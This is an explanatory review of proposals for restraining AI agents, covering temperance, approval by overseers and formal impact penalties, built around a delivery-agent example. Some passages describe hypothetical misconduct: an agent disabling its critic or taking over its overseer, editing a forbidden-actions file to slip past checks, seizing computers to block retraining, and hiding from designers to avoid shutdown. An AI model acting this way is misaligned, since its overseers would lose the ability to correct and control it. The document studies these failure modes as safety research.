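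Using an overseer makes the proposal possible to build, but it also brings back the problem of learning from limited examples. If the delivery company's overseer has only labelled plans like A, B and C, all as "acceptable", the agent has no evidence about which plans the overseer would reject. It would have to guess whether the overseer approves of closing the roads, just as the reward model had to guess the score. The proposal is much safer if the agent must show an unfamiliar plan to the overseer before acting. Murray's algorithm does not specify whether it must, since it only requires that the overseer *would* approve.

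One advantage of a yes-or-no verdict over a score is that the overseer only has to judge that road closure is unacceptable, not how much worse it is than night shifts. Errors of degree, such as the exaggerated gap between night shifts and better routes, therefore don't affect the filter.

Murray concedes that a capable agent might corrupt the check. In an architecture where one module acts and another criticises, the agent could disable the critic. An approval-directed agent could become certain that it understood its overseer better than the overseer did, take over the overseer's role and approve whatever it wanted. He calls this "overseer hacking" and encourages research on it, but has no solution.

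The paramedic algorithm seems particularly exposed because it checks one action at a time. Suppose the delivery agent can edit a configuration file that lists forbidden actions. Editing the file breaks no law and no promise to customers, and the overseer may never have labelled anything like it. If the agent estimates utility several steps ahead, the edit scores 10 because it lets the agent close the roads on the next step. The agent edits the file, and road closure passes the next check. To prevent this, the filters would have to cover whole plans, including what the agent intends to do later, or the file would have to be out of the agent's reach.

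### Inner restraint and outward effects

The Stoic framework fits awkwardly with limits on impact. Murray argues that nobody should judge an agent by factors outside its control, and that an agent behaves correctly if it acts virtuously, whatever the outcome. But impact is an agent's effect on the world, and designers want to limit it because of the consequences.

The two ideas are compatible if the limit applies to the impact the agent predicts before it acts. A forecast is an internal state, and an agent that reasonably predicts an impact of 2 has kept to a limit of 2 even if an unforeseeable accident follows. This reading fits the Stoics' practice of adding "fate permitting" to their plans, which recognised that they controlled their actions but not the outcomes. Murray suggests that a machine's equivalent is to track the uncertainty in its plans.

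Under this reading, an agent could harm the city and still count as temperate because it did not predict the harm. For example, an agent with a poor model of traffic might predict an impact of 1 for closing the roads, and so close them. Designers therefore need to compare forecasts with actual outcomes, which means judging by consequences after all. A footnote in Murray's paper credits Eric Scott with a way of doing this fairly by looking at a large number of trials. If a plan has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident, a single run is weak evidence about the agent, because an accident could be bad luck. In 10,000 runs there should be about ten accidents, and a much larger number would suggest that the agent's forecasts are wrong.

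Murray's interest in internal states is more useful for judging whether an agent's restraint will last. An agent may stay below its impact ceiling because it has no inclination to exceed it, or because it expects someone to switch it off if it does. The two agents behave identically until the threat of shutdown disappears, so telling them apart before then requires examining their internal states. Murray offers no method for doing so beyond general support for transparent systems.

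### Why good rules may not make an agent safe

Half of the paramedic algorithm's protection comes from its deontological step, which checks obligations. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, the philosopher William D'Alessandro argues that an AI system could follow respectable moral rules and still be a danger to humanity. He distinguishes moral alignment, where plausible moral rules guide a system's behaviour, from safety, where the system doesn't unduly harm or endanger people. For example, an abusive chatbot that can only talk to a few thick-skinned researchers is safe without being moral.

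Murray's main example starts from a principle many deontologists accept, that the reasons against harming are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting. People who have a child help bring about all the pains and pleasures of that child's life. If causing pain counts as harming, the principle forbids having children unless the pleasures are far greater than the pains, which may not be true of an ordinary life. An AI system that accepted this argument might regard helping humanity expand as a terrible wrong.

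Such a system might simply refuse to help, but D'Alessandro describes other possibilities. If it expected people to use it to create 10²³ new beings, and it wanted to minimise the wrongs it would ever commit, it could decide to kill about 10 billion people to avoid helping. If it refused to commit any serious wrong along the way, it might instead try to persuade humanity to stop reproducing, perhaps with superhuman skill.

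This chain of reasoning depends on the system following its principles wherever they lead. Most people who found that their favourite moral theory recommended extinction would reject the theory, and a system trained on human judgements might do the same, but D'Alessandro argues that designers can't rely on this. His argument shows that moral rules are not enough for safety, which is a serious problem for an algorithm that relies on filters of this kind. He doesn't claim that such disasters are likely, or that moral training is pointless.

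Temperance also has an unexpected advantage over duty. A limit on impact would rule out sterilising or killing everyone, even if every moral argument the system had favoured it, because the impact would be enormous. But the limit must constrain the agent's own actions and not become a goal for it to pursue. D'Alessandro notes that an agent intent on reducing its harmful effects on the future may find that the surest method is to restrict other people's actions too.

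Adding an absolute safety rule to a moral theory is also difficult. If the rule forbids any action with a non-zero chance of serious harm, it forbids almost everything, including night shifts and better routes, since either might cause a fatal crash. If the rule instead allows actions whose chance of harm is below some threshold, the threshold is arbitrary, and the rule gives no guidance when every option exceeds it, as in D'Alessandro's example of a forced choice between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction. Murray's algorithm likewise doesn't specify what to do when no action passes its checks. He suggests that an agent forced to choose among bad options should remember the choice and look for better options later, but this doesn't help it make the choice.

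An impact ceiling raises the same question about risk, because designers would have to decide whether it applies to a plan's average impact or its worst case. Suppose a plan has a 99% chance of an impact of 1 and a 1% chance of an impact of 9. Its average impact is 1.08, well under a ceiling of 2, but its worst case is as bad as closing the roads. Murray's paragraph does not specify which figure the ceiling should limit.

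D'Alessandro says little about virtue ethics itself, setting it aside because it has no widely accepted formulation that makes straightforward predictions about safety. This is the vagueness objection again, and it is stronger here because a designer can't test a filter if nobody can predict what it will block.

### Whether it is rational to hold back

Murray describes temperance as "at odds with" maximising. Many economists and philosophers would therefore call a temperate agent irrational, but the philosopher Michael Slote disagrees in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (1985). His lectures are about people, not machines, but they contain a fuller defence of restraint than Murray's paper.

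Slote gives the example of someone at work who turns down a free snack because they are fine as they are, although they would enjoy it and have no worries about their weight or their dinner. In another example, the hero of a fairy tale gets one wish and asks for enough money to live comfortably, knowing that he could have asked for more. Slote argues that such people really do turn down something better for themselves and are not pursuing some subtler benefit, just as a person who sacrifices their life for others is not secretly pursuing their own good.

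The philosopher Philip Pettit objected that a moderate person has a reason to choose what is good enough, but no reason to choose it over something better. Slote replies that rational choice doesn't always require such a reason, since a person can sensibly pick either of two equally good options. He adds that the moderate person does have a reason, because the better option is much more than she needs. To show that people already accept this kind of reason, he imagines being offered one or two free copies of the morning paper. He argues that many people would take just one, even if a second were no trouble to carry and taking it deprived nobody.

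The reply about equal options is weak, because Pettit's complaint concerns options that are not equal. The appeal to need is better, because it at least shows that holding back can be intelligible, which undermines the assumption that any sensible agent must maximise. Slote's second reason for moderation is that the present state of affairs is already satisfactory. This resembles the preference for leaving the world alone that designers try to capture with an impact measure.

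Slote's reasons for admiring moderation are less relevant to machines. He thinks that people who always seek the best for themselves lack spontaneity and seem needy, and he regards moderation as a virtue, though perhaps a minor one. A delivery agent's neediness would not matter if it chose good plans. The reason to restrain it is that its highest scores are the least trustworthy. In Slote's terms, this reason is closer to the view of the Epicureans, who recommended moderation as a means to a more pleasant life overall, than to his own view that moderation needs no further purpose.

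But designers who want restraint as a means may still want the agent to hold it in Slote's way. An agent that held back only because it expected a higher score in the long run would stop holding back as soon as it calculated otherwise. The delivery agent would do so immediately, because closing the roads is the best available plan by its own scores. Slote distinguishes between limits on pursuing one's own good that come from outside, such as concern for others, and limits that come from within. The paramedic algorithm imposes limits from outside, and the agent would still prefer the forbidden plan.

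Even limiting an agent's own desires does not guarantee small effects. Slote's moderate person wants less for herself, but Slote allows her to take the higher of two firm offers for her house if doing so takes no extra effort. A delivery agent that already has all five plans available is in much the same position. Slote also rejects the Stoic ideal of complete indifference to people and things, which he considers moderation taken to excess and probably impossible for human beings.

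### A virtue that the agent would want to keep

Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, build their case on Aristotle, for whom temperance meant desiring bodily pleasures in the right amount, with practical wisdom to judge that amount. They treat reward as a machine's rough equivalent of pleasure and connect excess with Goodhart's law. They conclude that a moral machine should always remain uncertain about its reward function, so that it doesn't try to exploit that function. As with Petersen's pool of candidate functions, this helps only if the machine gives enough weight to a function close to the right one.

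Berberich and Diepold make a much bolder claim about control. They argue that a temperate AI would never want limitless self-improvement, because that would be an excess, or want to remove its temperance, because that would be part of its character. They contrast this with safety barriers in the agent's code, which a superintelligent system could rewrite. They have not tested their argument on any system.

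The claim about self-improvement is close to true by definition, and the difficulty is building a machine that fits the definition. The claim about permanence is more interesting, but it applies to bad motives as well as good ones. Soares's agent that valued a world full of dolls would also have reason to keep its values. If training produced an agent that was temperate only in situations like those in its training data, the agent might defend that version of temperance just as firmly, and so lose the modesty Murray wanted, which was an openness to correction.

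Their proposed method of teaching virtue adds to the worry. A machine would watch people of good character, infer the reward function that best explains their behaviour, and learn to act on it. The inferred reward is a learned utility function, and it has gaps because it is based on limited examples. For example, people of good character rarely get the chance to close a city's roads, so their behaviour provides little evidence that they would decline to do so.

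### Restraint as a practice

*After Orthogonality*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, tries to specify how an agent with a virtue would make decisions. Its slogan is "promote x x-ingly". A person who cares about honesty tries to make the future more honest, but by honest means. The essay contrasts this with an AI system that maximises its own future corrigibility. Such a system might violently remake the world so that nobody could ever make it less corrigible. The essay considers flat prohibitions no better, because an advanced system may find ways around them.

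The proposed decision rule adds two terms. One rates how well the action displays the virtue, and the other rates how much of the virtue the agent can expect to display in future. Both terms are capped, with a lower cap on the future term. For example, if the virtue is restraint and the caps are 10 for the action and 3 for the future, carrying on with an ordinary task might score 9 + 1 = 10. Seizing the company's computers, so that nobody can retrain the agent to be less restrained, would score 1 + 3 = 4. Without a cap, the future term might be worth thousands, and the agent would seize the computers. The rule still lets the agent give up a little restraint now for more later, since an action that scores 8 + 3 = 11 beats the ordinary task.

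This deals with the danger D'Alessandro noticed, that an agent might restrict other people to limit its own effects. It is less clear what stops an agent from doing harm in pursuit of some other activity. Murray asks whether an AI mathematician devoted to mathematical excellence would take over the Earth for computing power, and calls the prospects of avoiding this good but not simple. Murray also imagines an AI marriage counsellor on Mars that consumes the Earth's resources to serve one couple better. Murray's answer is that virtues such as kindness and carefulness should govern how the agent does everything else.

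The proposal therefore depends entirely on the ratings. Murray suggests that a reward model, most likely based on a language model, could supply them at the start of training, and human experts could judge whether later versions capture the virtue better. An upper bound limits how much the agent can gain from a misjudged action, but it does not stop the agent from choosing one. If the reward model rates a harmful action at 10 for restraint and the ordinary task at 9, the agent takes the harmful action whenever the future terms are equal.

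The essay also argues that an agent can reliably hold a virtue only if acting on that virtue is an effective way of spreading it. Honesty and kindness plausibly meet this condition, because others tend to return them. Restraint is a harder case, because an agent that declines to gather resources and influence has less of both to use in encouraging restraint in others. For example, a delivery company whose agent keeps within tight limits could lose business to one whose agent doesn't, and restrained agents would then become rarer however well they behaved.

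## How an agent's impact can be defined and penalised

Murray called for limits on impact but gave no formula for it. Two years earlier, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had written down a general form for an agent that does its task while changing little else:

U = *u* − μ*R*

This is the impact penalty from the delivery example, with the weight written as μ instead of λ. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that a powerful AI assigned to filter spam could do it by shutting down the internet. The usual remedy is to add more and more safety conditions to the goal. They instead try to define a small impact in general terms, so that the AI filters a few more messages and otherwise leaves the world alone.

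### What the weight does

The delivery agent's choice depends on λ as follows.

| Weight λ | Plan with the highest *u* − λ*R* | True value *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | E. Close the city's roads to other traffic | −60 |
| 1/3 to 3/4 | D. Cancel every order likely to be late | −10 |
| 3/4 to 2 | C. Night shifts | 5 |
| 2 to 4 | B. Better routes | 4 |
| Above 4 | A. Do nothing | 0 |

Each value of λ at which the agent switches from one action to another equals the difference in their scores divided by the difference in their impacts. Closing the roads scores 1 point more than cancelling orders and has 3 points more impact, so the agent switches between them at λ = 1/3.

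The designers can't see the last column, so they have to find a good weight some other way. They could start with a very high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. In this example the agent would first choose better routes, which is safe. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that an agent could go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. Suppose the learned score for closing the roads were 40 instead of 10. Closing the roads would then beat doing nothing as soon as λ fell below 40/9 (about 4.4), while better routes would still score lower than doing nothing. The agent would close the roads first, and no weight would lead it to choose better routes or night shifts.

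For this reason, Armstrong and Levinstein want *u* to have an upper bound, with scores near that bound fairly easy to reach. If no plan can score more than 10 and doing nothing scores 0, the agent never accepts an impact above 10/λ. Setting the upper bound lower helps more. If the delivery score stopped at 6, which night shifts already reach, cancelling orders and closing the roads would add impact without adding to the score. The agent would choose night shifts at any weight between 0 and 2.

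The penalty also helps in the earlier case where closing the roads raised the expected value of a bounded score from 9.5 to 9.99. If the impacts are the same as in the delivery example, closing the roads has 7 points more impact than night shifts, so any penalty weight above 0.07 outweighs the gain of 0.49.

*R*, by contrast, should have no upper bound. If it were capped at 9, the agent would get no larger a penalty for closing every road in the country than for closing the roads of one city.

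### Penalties and ceilings

An impact ceiling needs no weight, although a ceiling as high as 6 would let the delivery agent cancel the orders.

Penalising impact and setting a ceiling on it are mathematically related. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the weight can be read as the Lagrange multiplier of an implied constraint, meaning the penalty per unit of impact at which a penalised agent makes the same choice as one under a ceiling. For example, a weight of 1 and a ceiling of 2 both lead to night shifts. But some ceilings have no matching weight. If night shifts scored 4.5 instead of 6, an agent under a ceiling of 2 would still choose them, but a penalised agent never would. As the weight λ fell below 1, it would switch directly from better routes to cancelling orders.

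Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, prefer a penalty to a constraint because constraints are inflexible. For example, a rule against irreversible changes would stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette, however much people wanted the omelette. Suppose that breaking the eggs and breaking a vase each have an impact of 5, that the omelette is worth 20 points, and that walking through the vase saves time worth 1 point. A ceiling on impact would allow both actions if it were 5 or higher, and forbid both if it were lower. With a penalty of λ = 1, the agent would gain a net 15 points by breaking the eggs and lose a net 4 by breaking the vase, so it would make the omelette and avoid the vase.

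That result depends on the scores being about right. If a learned utility function overrated the shortcut at 10 points, the agent would break the vase despite the penalty. A ceiling on impact would still apply, however high the score.

### Every action changes everything a little

Both methods need a number for *R*, which is awkward to define in physical terms. If impact meant any physical difference, every plan would have an enormous impact, because any action, including doing nothing, rearranges particles, and the differences grow with time. For example, a van that leaves a minute early changes which cars stop at the next traffic light, and eventually who meets whom.

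Armstrong and Levinstein therefore look for important differences, such as the AI escaping and taking over the world, rather than the US president's atoms being slightly to the left of where they would have been. Their measures count only effects that somebody could have predicted in advance, because the size of the eventual effect is not a good guide to impact. For example, they imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They would still call this a low impact, because any number of trivial events could have swung the election.

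Defining a measure of impact requires choosing a baseline to compare the world with, and a way of measuring how far the world is from that baseline.

### Choosing a baseline

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the baseline is a reference point for measuring change, not a standard for judging how well the agent performs. The baseline can be a bad state of affairs, as long as the agent doesn't cause it.

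The simplest baseline for measuring impact is the state of the world when the agent starts work. This goes wrong wherever the world changes by itself. In a simulated restaurant that Krakovna and colleagues designed, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent can reduce its measured impact by taking the sushi off the belt, which they call interference. Similarly, a delivery agent would have a reason to stop rival firms from delivering their parcels.

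The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. From then on the world differs from the baseline, in which the vase is in pieces. If the agent loses 1 point for each step at which the world differs from the baseline, and 18 steps remain, it loses 18 points by keeping the vase safe. It scores higher if it collects its reward, then puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break, which is known as offsetting.

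Armstrong and Levinstein use a version of this baseline in which the AI never starts. To make the comparison meaningful, they send the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box, so that people don't react just because it is running.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalised once for lifting the vase off the belt, and putting it back does not reduce the penalty. This comparison can miss delayed effects, because once the agent has dropped a vase from a tall building, the vase will break whether or not the agent acts again. The measure must therefore compare two simulated futures, one after the action and one after doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on in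 both.

This baseline fails in an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the simulation assumes that it does nothing afterwards. A moment later, the broken vase is part of the new baseline, so the agent gets no credit for closing the door. If the measure counts every difference from the baseline, closing the door even adds to the penalty, since it changes what would otherwise happen.

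People want the agent to close the door it opened but not to undo its rescue of the vase. Lindner and colleagues explain the difference by whether an effect is a consequence of completing the task or only a step towards it. Krakovna and colleagues recommend the baseline that runs from the start, together with a task reward that the agent keeps receiving for as long as the vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also make the agent ignore other harm while the vase is intact. Many tasks also have no clear point of completion, and a continuing reward gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph to identify which effects follow from the goal, and letting the agent undo only the others. This requires a correct graph and a task with a definite goal, so they regard the problem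 as unsolved.

Doing nothing can also be the most dangerous option. If the agent is driving on a winding road, inaction at any moment leads to a crash. An agent with the stepwise baseline could then spill coffee all over the car without penalty, because the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. Such a task needs a baseline such as "follow the road", and designers have no general method for finding one.

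### Comparing the world with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein's best-known measure describes the world by an enormous list of variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if all the variables match. Write X for the event that the AI starts, ¬X for the event that it doesn't, and *V* for a particular combination of values. Then

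*R* = max |P(*V* | X) − P(*V* | ¬X)|

where the maximum runs over all combinations. The thought is that an AI could not take over the world without disturbing some of the variables, although it could easily make a few deliveries without doing so.

Suppose the only variable is whether the ring road is busy or empty at noon, and that it is empty on 1% of days without the agent. If better routes raise this to 1.1%, their impact is 0.001. If closing the roads raises it to 100%, the impact is 0.99. Delaying one van by a minute might change the traffic in ways nobody could foresee, but it leaves the probabilities almost the same, so its impact is close to zero.

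The formula works less well with many variables. Thirty independent variables, each equally likely to be yes or no, produce about a billion combinations, each with a probability of about one in a billion. If the AI fixed one variable, half of the combinations would become twice as likely and the rest impossible. No single probability would change by more than about one in a billion, so *R* would be tiny. Adding up all the changes and halving the total would give 0.5, which seems much more sensible. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of the maximum, and with billions of variables some change of this kind looks necessary. *R* also can't exceed 1, although they want it to have no bound. If task scores go up to 10, the weight has to be above 10 before the largest possible impact outweighs the best possible score.

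Comparing probabilities can also miss damage that the agent causes. Suppose a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. An agent that keeps the visitor out, but smashes the vase itself one time in ten, leaves the probability of a broken vase unchanged. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a similar case and conclude that the comparison should be with what would have happened on that particular occasion. They don't know how to make that comparison outside a simulation.

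This measure requires very little knowledge of human values. The designers don't have to define the variables precisely, since "the closing figures" can mean whatever signal comes down a certain wire. They have to leave out variables tied directly to whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use. The variables also have to be varied enough that any harm people care about would change at least one of them, so the designers need some idea of what people care about.

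Armstrong and Levinstein propose a second measure that uses values directly. It tests how much it matters to know that the AI started. Take a large set of utility functions *u′* and a large set of other facts about the world, and let S be any selection of those facts. Then

*R* = max |E(*u′* | S, X) − E(*u′* | S, ¬X)|

where E is the expected value and the maximum runs over all the functions and all selections of facts. For example, one function might score commuters' journeys. If it expects 7 points without the delivery agent, 6.9 with better routes and 1 with the roads closed, the impacts are 0.1 and 6.

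The extra facts reveal effects that cancel out on average. Suppose a mayor is equally likely to win or lose re-election, and an AI would raise a function's value by 3 points if the mayor won and lower it by 3 if the mayor lost. The AI's expected effect would be zero, but anyone who knew the election result would expect a change of 3 points.

The set of functions protects what people value only if it contains something close to human values, though nobody has to know which function that is. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest asking an AI to choose a set that probably covers the utility functions humans have or might have. This resembles the pool of candidate functions that Petersen describes, except that the agent has to avoid changing the value of any of them much in either direction, so a great improvement for commuters would also count as a large impact.

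They also consider defining an AI's impact by how easy the AI is to detect. If no trace remains of a nineteenth-century Londoner, that person probably had a very low impact. Their formula compares two hypotheses, that the AI started and that it didn't. It finds the smallest share of all the data about some future period that an ideal observer would need before one hypothesis made the data more than ten times as likely as the other. The result is larger for an AI that is harder to detect, so designers would have to invert it before using it as a penalty.

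All these measures also count the effects people want. Armstrong and Levinstein exempt a chosen output by comparing the world in which the AI sends a message with one in which a random generator happens to send the same message. For the delivery agent, the message could be a list of routes for the drivers. The list's effects would not be penalised, but closing the roads by other means would be. The message could still be dangerous, because the penalty does not cover what it causes.

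### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure an agent's impact by what it makes impossible. A simple version penalises the agent if it can no longer get back to the baseline. But breaking one vase is irreversible and already brings the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred more doesn't increase the penalty.

Their measure, relative reachability, instead counts how many states of the world the agent can no longer reach. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

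Reach(*x*, *y*) = E[γ^*N*]

where *N* is the number of steps the agent needs if it takes the best route, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81. With γ = 1, all that matters is whether the agent can get there at all. If *s* is the current state and *b* is the baseline, the impact is the average loss over all states *y*:

*R* = average of max(Reach(*b*, *y*) − Reach(*s*, *y*), 0)

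One example has two vases and four possible states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. In the baseline, both vases are intact and the agent can reach all four states. After breaking the first vase, it can no longer reach the states where both are intact or only the second is broken. With γ = 1, the impact is therefore 2/4, or one half. Breaking both vases leaves only one reachable state, so the impact is 3/4.

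Each broken vase halves the number of states the agent can reach, so with a hundred vases, breaking the first has an impact of 0.5, the first two together 0.75, and the first ten together 0.999. Once an agent has broken ten, breaking the other ninety adds almost nothing to its impact. This is better than a measure that doesn't change at all after the first vase, but the first few vases still account for most of the impact. A hundred vases also have 2¹⁰⁰ states, far too many to check, and Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact version of the measure is impractical for anything more complex than a small grid world.

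The formula uses no information about human values, so a cathedral that can be either intact or ruined counts for exactly as much as a vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving the states different weights, which a system could learn from human feedback. Those weights would be a learned utility function and would have the same problems as any other.

### Attainable utility preservation

An agent that seizes control of the roads might still be able to reach every state it could reach before, and it would be able to reach many more. Relative reachability counts only losses in what the agent can reach, so it could give the seizure an impact of zero. Turner and colleagues' alternative, attainable utility preservation (AUP), also counts gains.

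The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it doesn't pursue. For each goal *i*, Q*ᵢ*(*a*) is the highest expected total reward the agent could go on to earn for that goal after taking action *a*. The penalty adds up the changes compared with doing nothing:

Penalty(*a*) = Σ |Q*ᵢ*(*a*) − Q*ᵢ*(nothing)|

Rewards for the auxiliary goals could be in any units, so the agent divides the penalty by a scale, usually the sum of Q*ᵢ*(nothing) over all the goals. It then maximises its task reward minus λ times this scaled penalty.

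Suppose the delivery agent has three auxiliary goals: stacking pallets, visiting every district and photographing bridges. The numbers below are invented.

| Action | Pallets | Districts | Bridges | Penalty | Penalty ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Night shifts | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Close the roads | 4 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 0.8 |

Night shifts tie up some vans, so the agent could visit slightly fewer districts. Closing the roads would make the agent much better at two of the goals. If the penalty counted only losses in the agent's abilities, night shifts would have the larger impact. When the penalty also counts gains, the agent prefers night shifts to closing the roads at any penalty weight above about 5.7.

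Turner and colleagues penalise gains in an agent's ability, even those that make it better at doing the right thing, because people must remain able to correct it. Suppose that someone would switch the agent off if it did nothing. Once off, it could earn no reward for any goal, so hiding from its designers would count as a large gain in ability and bring a large penalty. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such a penalty can also discourage an agent from making desirable changes.

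The auxiliary goals don't have to include the right one, and the designers can generate them at random. This works to the extent that actions which change an agent's ability to achieve one goal also change its ability to achieve others. Someone out hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, even though the two activities are unrelated. Likewise, spilling paint on a factory floor interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designers should have specified. How far this holds in practice is an empirical question.

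Attainable utility preservation (AUP) assumes almost nothing about human values, except that the agent's own abilities are a good guide to what matters to people. For example, night shifts might keep half the city awake without affecting the agent's ability to stack pallets, so a penalty based on that ability would miss the harm.

The scaling also makes the weight, λ, easier to interpret in some tasks. If reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, the agent can't earn anything more for its auxiliary goals. Its penalty before scaling then equals the scale, so its total is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, this total is negative and the agent never finishes the task.

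### Future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues argue that side effects matter partly because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. If the agent breaks a vase today, it can't put flowers in it tomorrow. Their future-tasks method gives the agent a bonus for remaining able to do other tasks, instead of a penalty for change.

Each future task is to reach a particular state of the world. Its value is γ^*N* if the agent would need *N* steps, as with reachability, and the bonus is proportional to the average value over all possible tasks. On its own, this bonus would encourage interference, since an agent could keep sushi-related tasks possible by taking the customer's food.

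To prevent this, the method imagines a second agent that has followed the baseline, usually by doing nothing since the start. The real agent gets credit for a task only once both agents would have finished it. In a predictable world, the credit for each task is therefore the smaller of the two agents' values.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and three future tasks are equally likely: arranging flowers in the vase, closing the door and serving the sushi. An agent that does nothing is two steps from the first task and one step from the second. It can't do the third, because the customer has eaten the sushi.

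| What the agent does | Flowers | Door | Sushi | Bonus without baseline | Bonus with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves everything alone | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Breaks the vase | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Takes the sushi | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

Without the baseline, taking the sushi earns the largest bonus. With it, taking the sushi gains nothing, while breaking the vase still costs 0.27.

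That loss of 0.27 equals the relative reachability penalty for the vase over the same three states. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the two methods create the same incentives in a predictable world. The newer method mainly adds a reason for the formula and a clearer place to include human values, because designers can make some future tasks more likely than others. The 2020 version treats every state as an equally likely goal, so it requires no knowledge of human values. As a result, a state in which all the residents are asleep counts no more than any other arrangement of the city.

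### Harmful and harmless impact

Impact measures that ignore values can lead an agent to choose the more harmful of two plans. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions each earn 10 points for production, but one releases 2 tonnes of poison and the other 5 tonnes of oxygen. If the penalty is λ points per tonne, the poison reaction scores 10 − 2λ and the oxygen reaction 10 − 5λ. No positive λ makes the AI choose the oxygen, because it chooses the poison when λ is below 5 and shuts the plant when λ is above 5.

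The penalty also discourages good side effects, because it doesn't distinguish them from bad ones. If the AI found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while it worked, the penalty would give it a reason not to do so.

A designer could fix this by putting values into the measure, for instance through AUP's auxiliary goals. Lindner and colleagues object that these goals would then have to be right in every situation the agent might meet, which brings back the original problem. Their objection is a little too strong, because a rough sense that poison is worse than oxygen is much easier to supply than a complete utility function and would be enough to change the AI's choice here. But the objection does undermine the hope that a measure of impact could make knowledge of human values unnecessary.

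### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly accepts that people have to supply some of the judgement. One practical reason is that the existing measures require an agent to observe the state of its environment, which is possible in a grid world but not in a city (*AI Agents Should be Regulated*, 2025).

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the structure of AUP but replaces its auxiliary goals with overseers. An overseer is anything that can score an action, such as a smaller language model or a simple safety check. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing.

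Suppose three overseers score the delivery plans for traffic, customer service and legality. Doing nothing scores 8, 8 and 10; night shifts score 8, 9 and 10; and closing the roads scores 0, 8 and 0. Night shifts therefore get a penalty of 1, and closing the roads gets 18. Nobody has to calculate what the agent could achieve in every possible future. But the formula still penalises improvements, and the entire penalty for night shifts comes from better customer service.

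Overman and Bayati also adjust the weight as the agent works:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

In the simplest case, the loss is 1 after a harmful outcome and 0 after a harmless one, α is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of the steps. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, each harmful outcome raises the weight λ by 0.095 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless outcomes therefore offset one harmful one, which matches the target of one in twenty. This removes much of the guesswork from choosing λ, provided that people notice the harm and can accept the mistakes. The method is poorly suited to preventing severe harms, such as an agent closing a city's roads, because it raises the weight only after harm has occurred.

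*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that imagines the results of an action and compares their value with that of the stepwise inaction baseline. The agent is penalised only for changes for the worse, so a reduction in carbon dioxide with no drawbacks would not be penalised. The penalty's accuracy depends on how well the agent estimates the value of the results it imagines.

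*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines side effects using something like an insurance contract, which lists the outside things that matter, such as financial ledgers, databases and messages to other people. An action has a side effect if it changes the likely state of anything on the list, compared with doing nothing, and the agent can't freely undo the change by itself within agreed limits of time and cost. Sending a payment therefore counts, but planning a route doesn't. This definition is much easier to apply to a current AI agent than a count of reachable states. However, it only determines whether an action has a side effect, not how large the effect is, and it ignores anything missing from the list. If the delivery company's contract covered only its own accounts and orders, closing the roads might not count as a side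 effect.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades whole agents instead of actions. Its scale runs from 0, for an agent that can only observe, to 1, for one that can reshape its surroundings in many ways. The scale draws on empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent's actions give it over future states. It classifies agents but does not penalise them, and empowerment is difficult to turn into a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising any loss of empowerment and found that an agent could escape the penalty by swapping one option for another. For example, an agent that broke a vase but saved some sushi might keep the same total control.

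## What tests of impact penalties have shown

Researchers have tested impact penalties in small grid worlds, in a much larger computer game and, more recently, on language-model agents. In most of these tests, the agent's reward specifies the task correctly but omits some kind of damage, and the researchers measure whether a penalty reduces that damage. A learned utility function can also misspecify the task itself, and the tests provide much less evidence about that case.

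### Grid worlds

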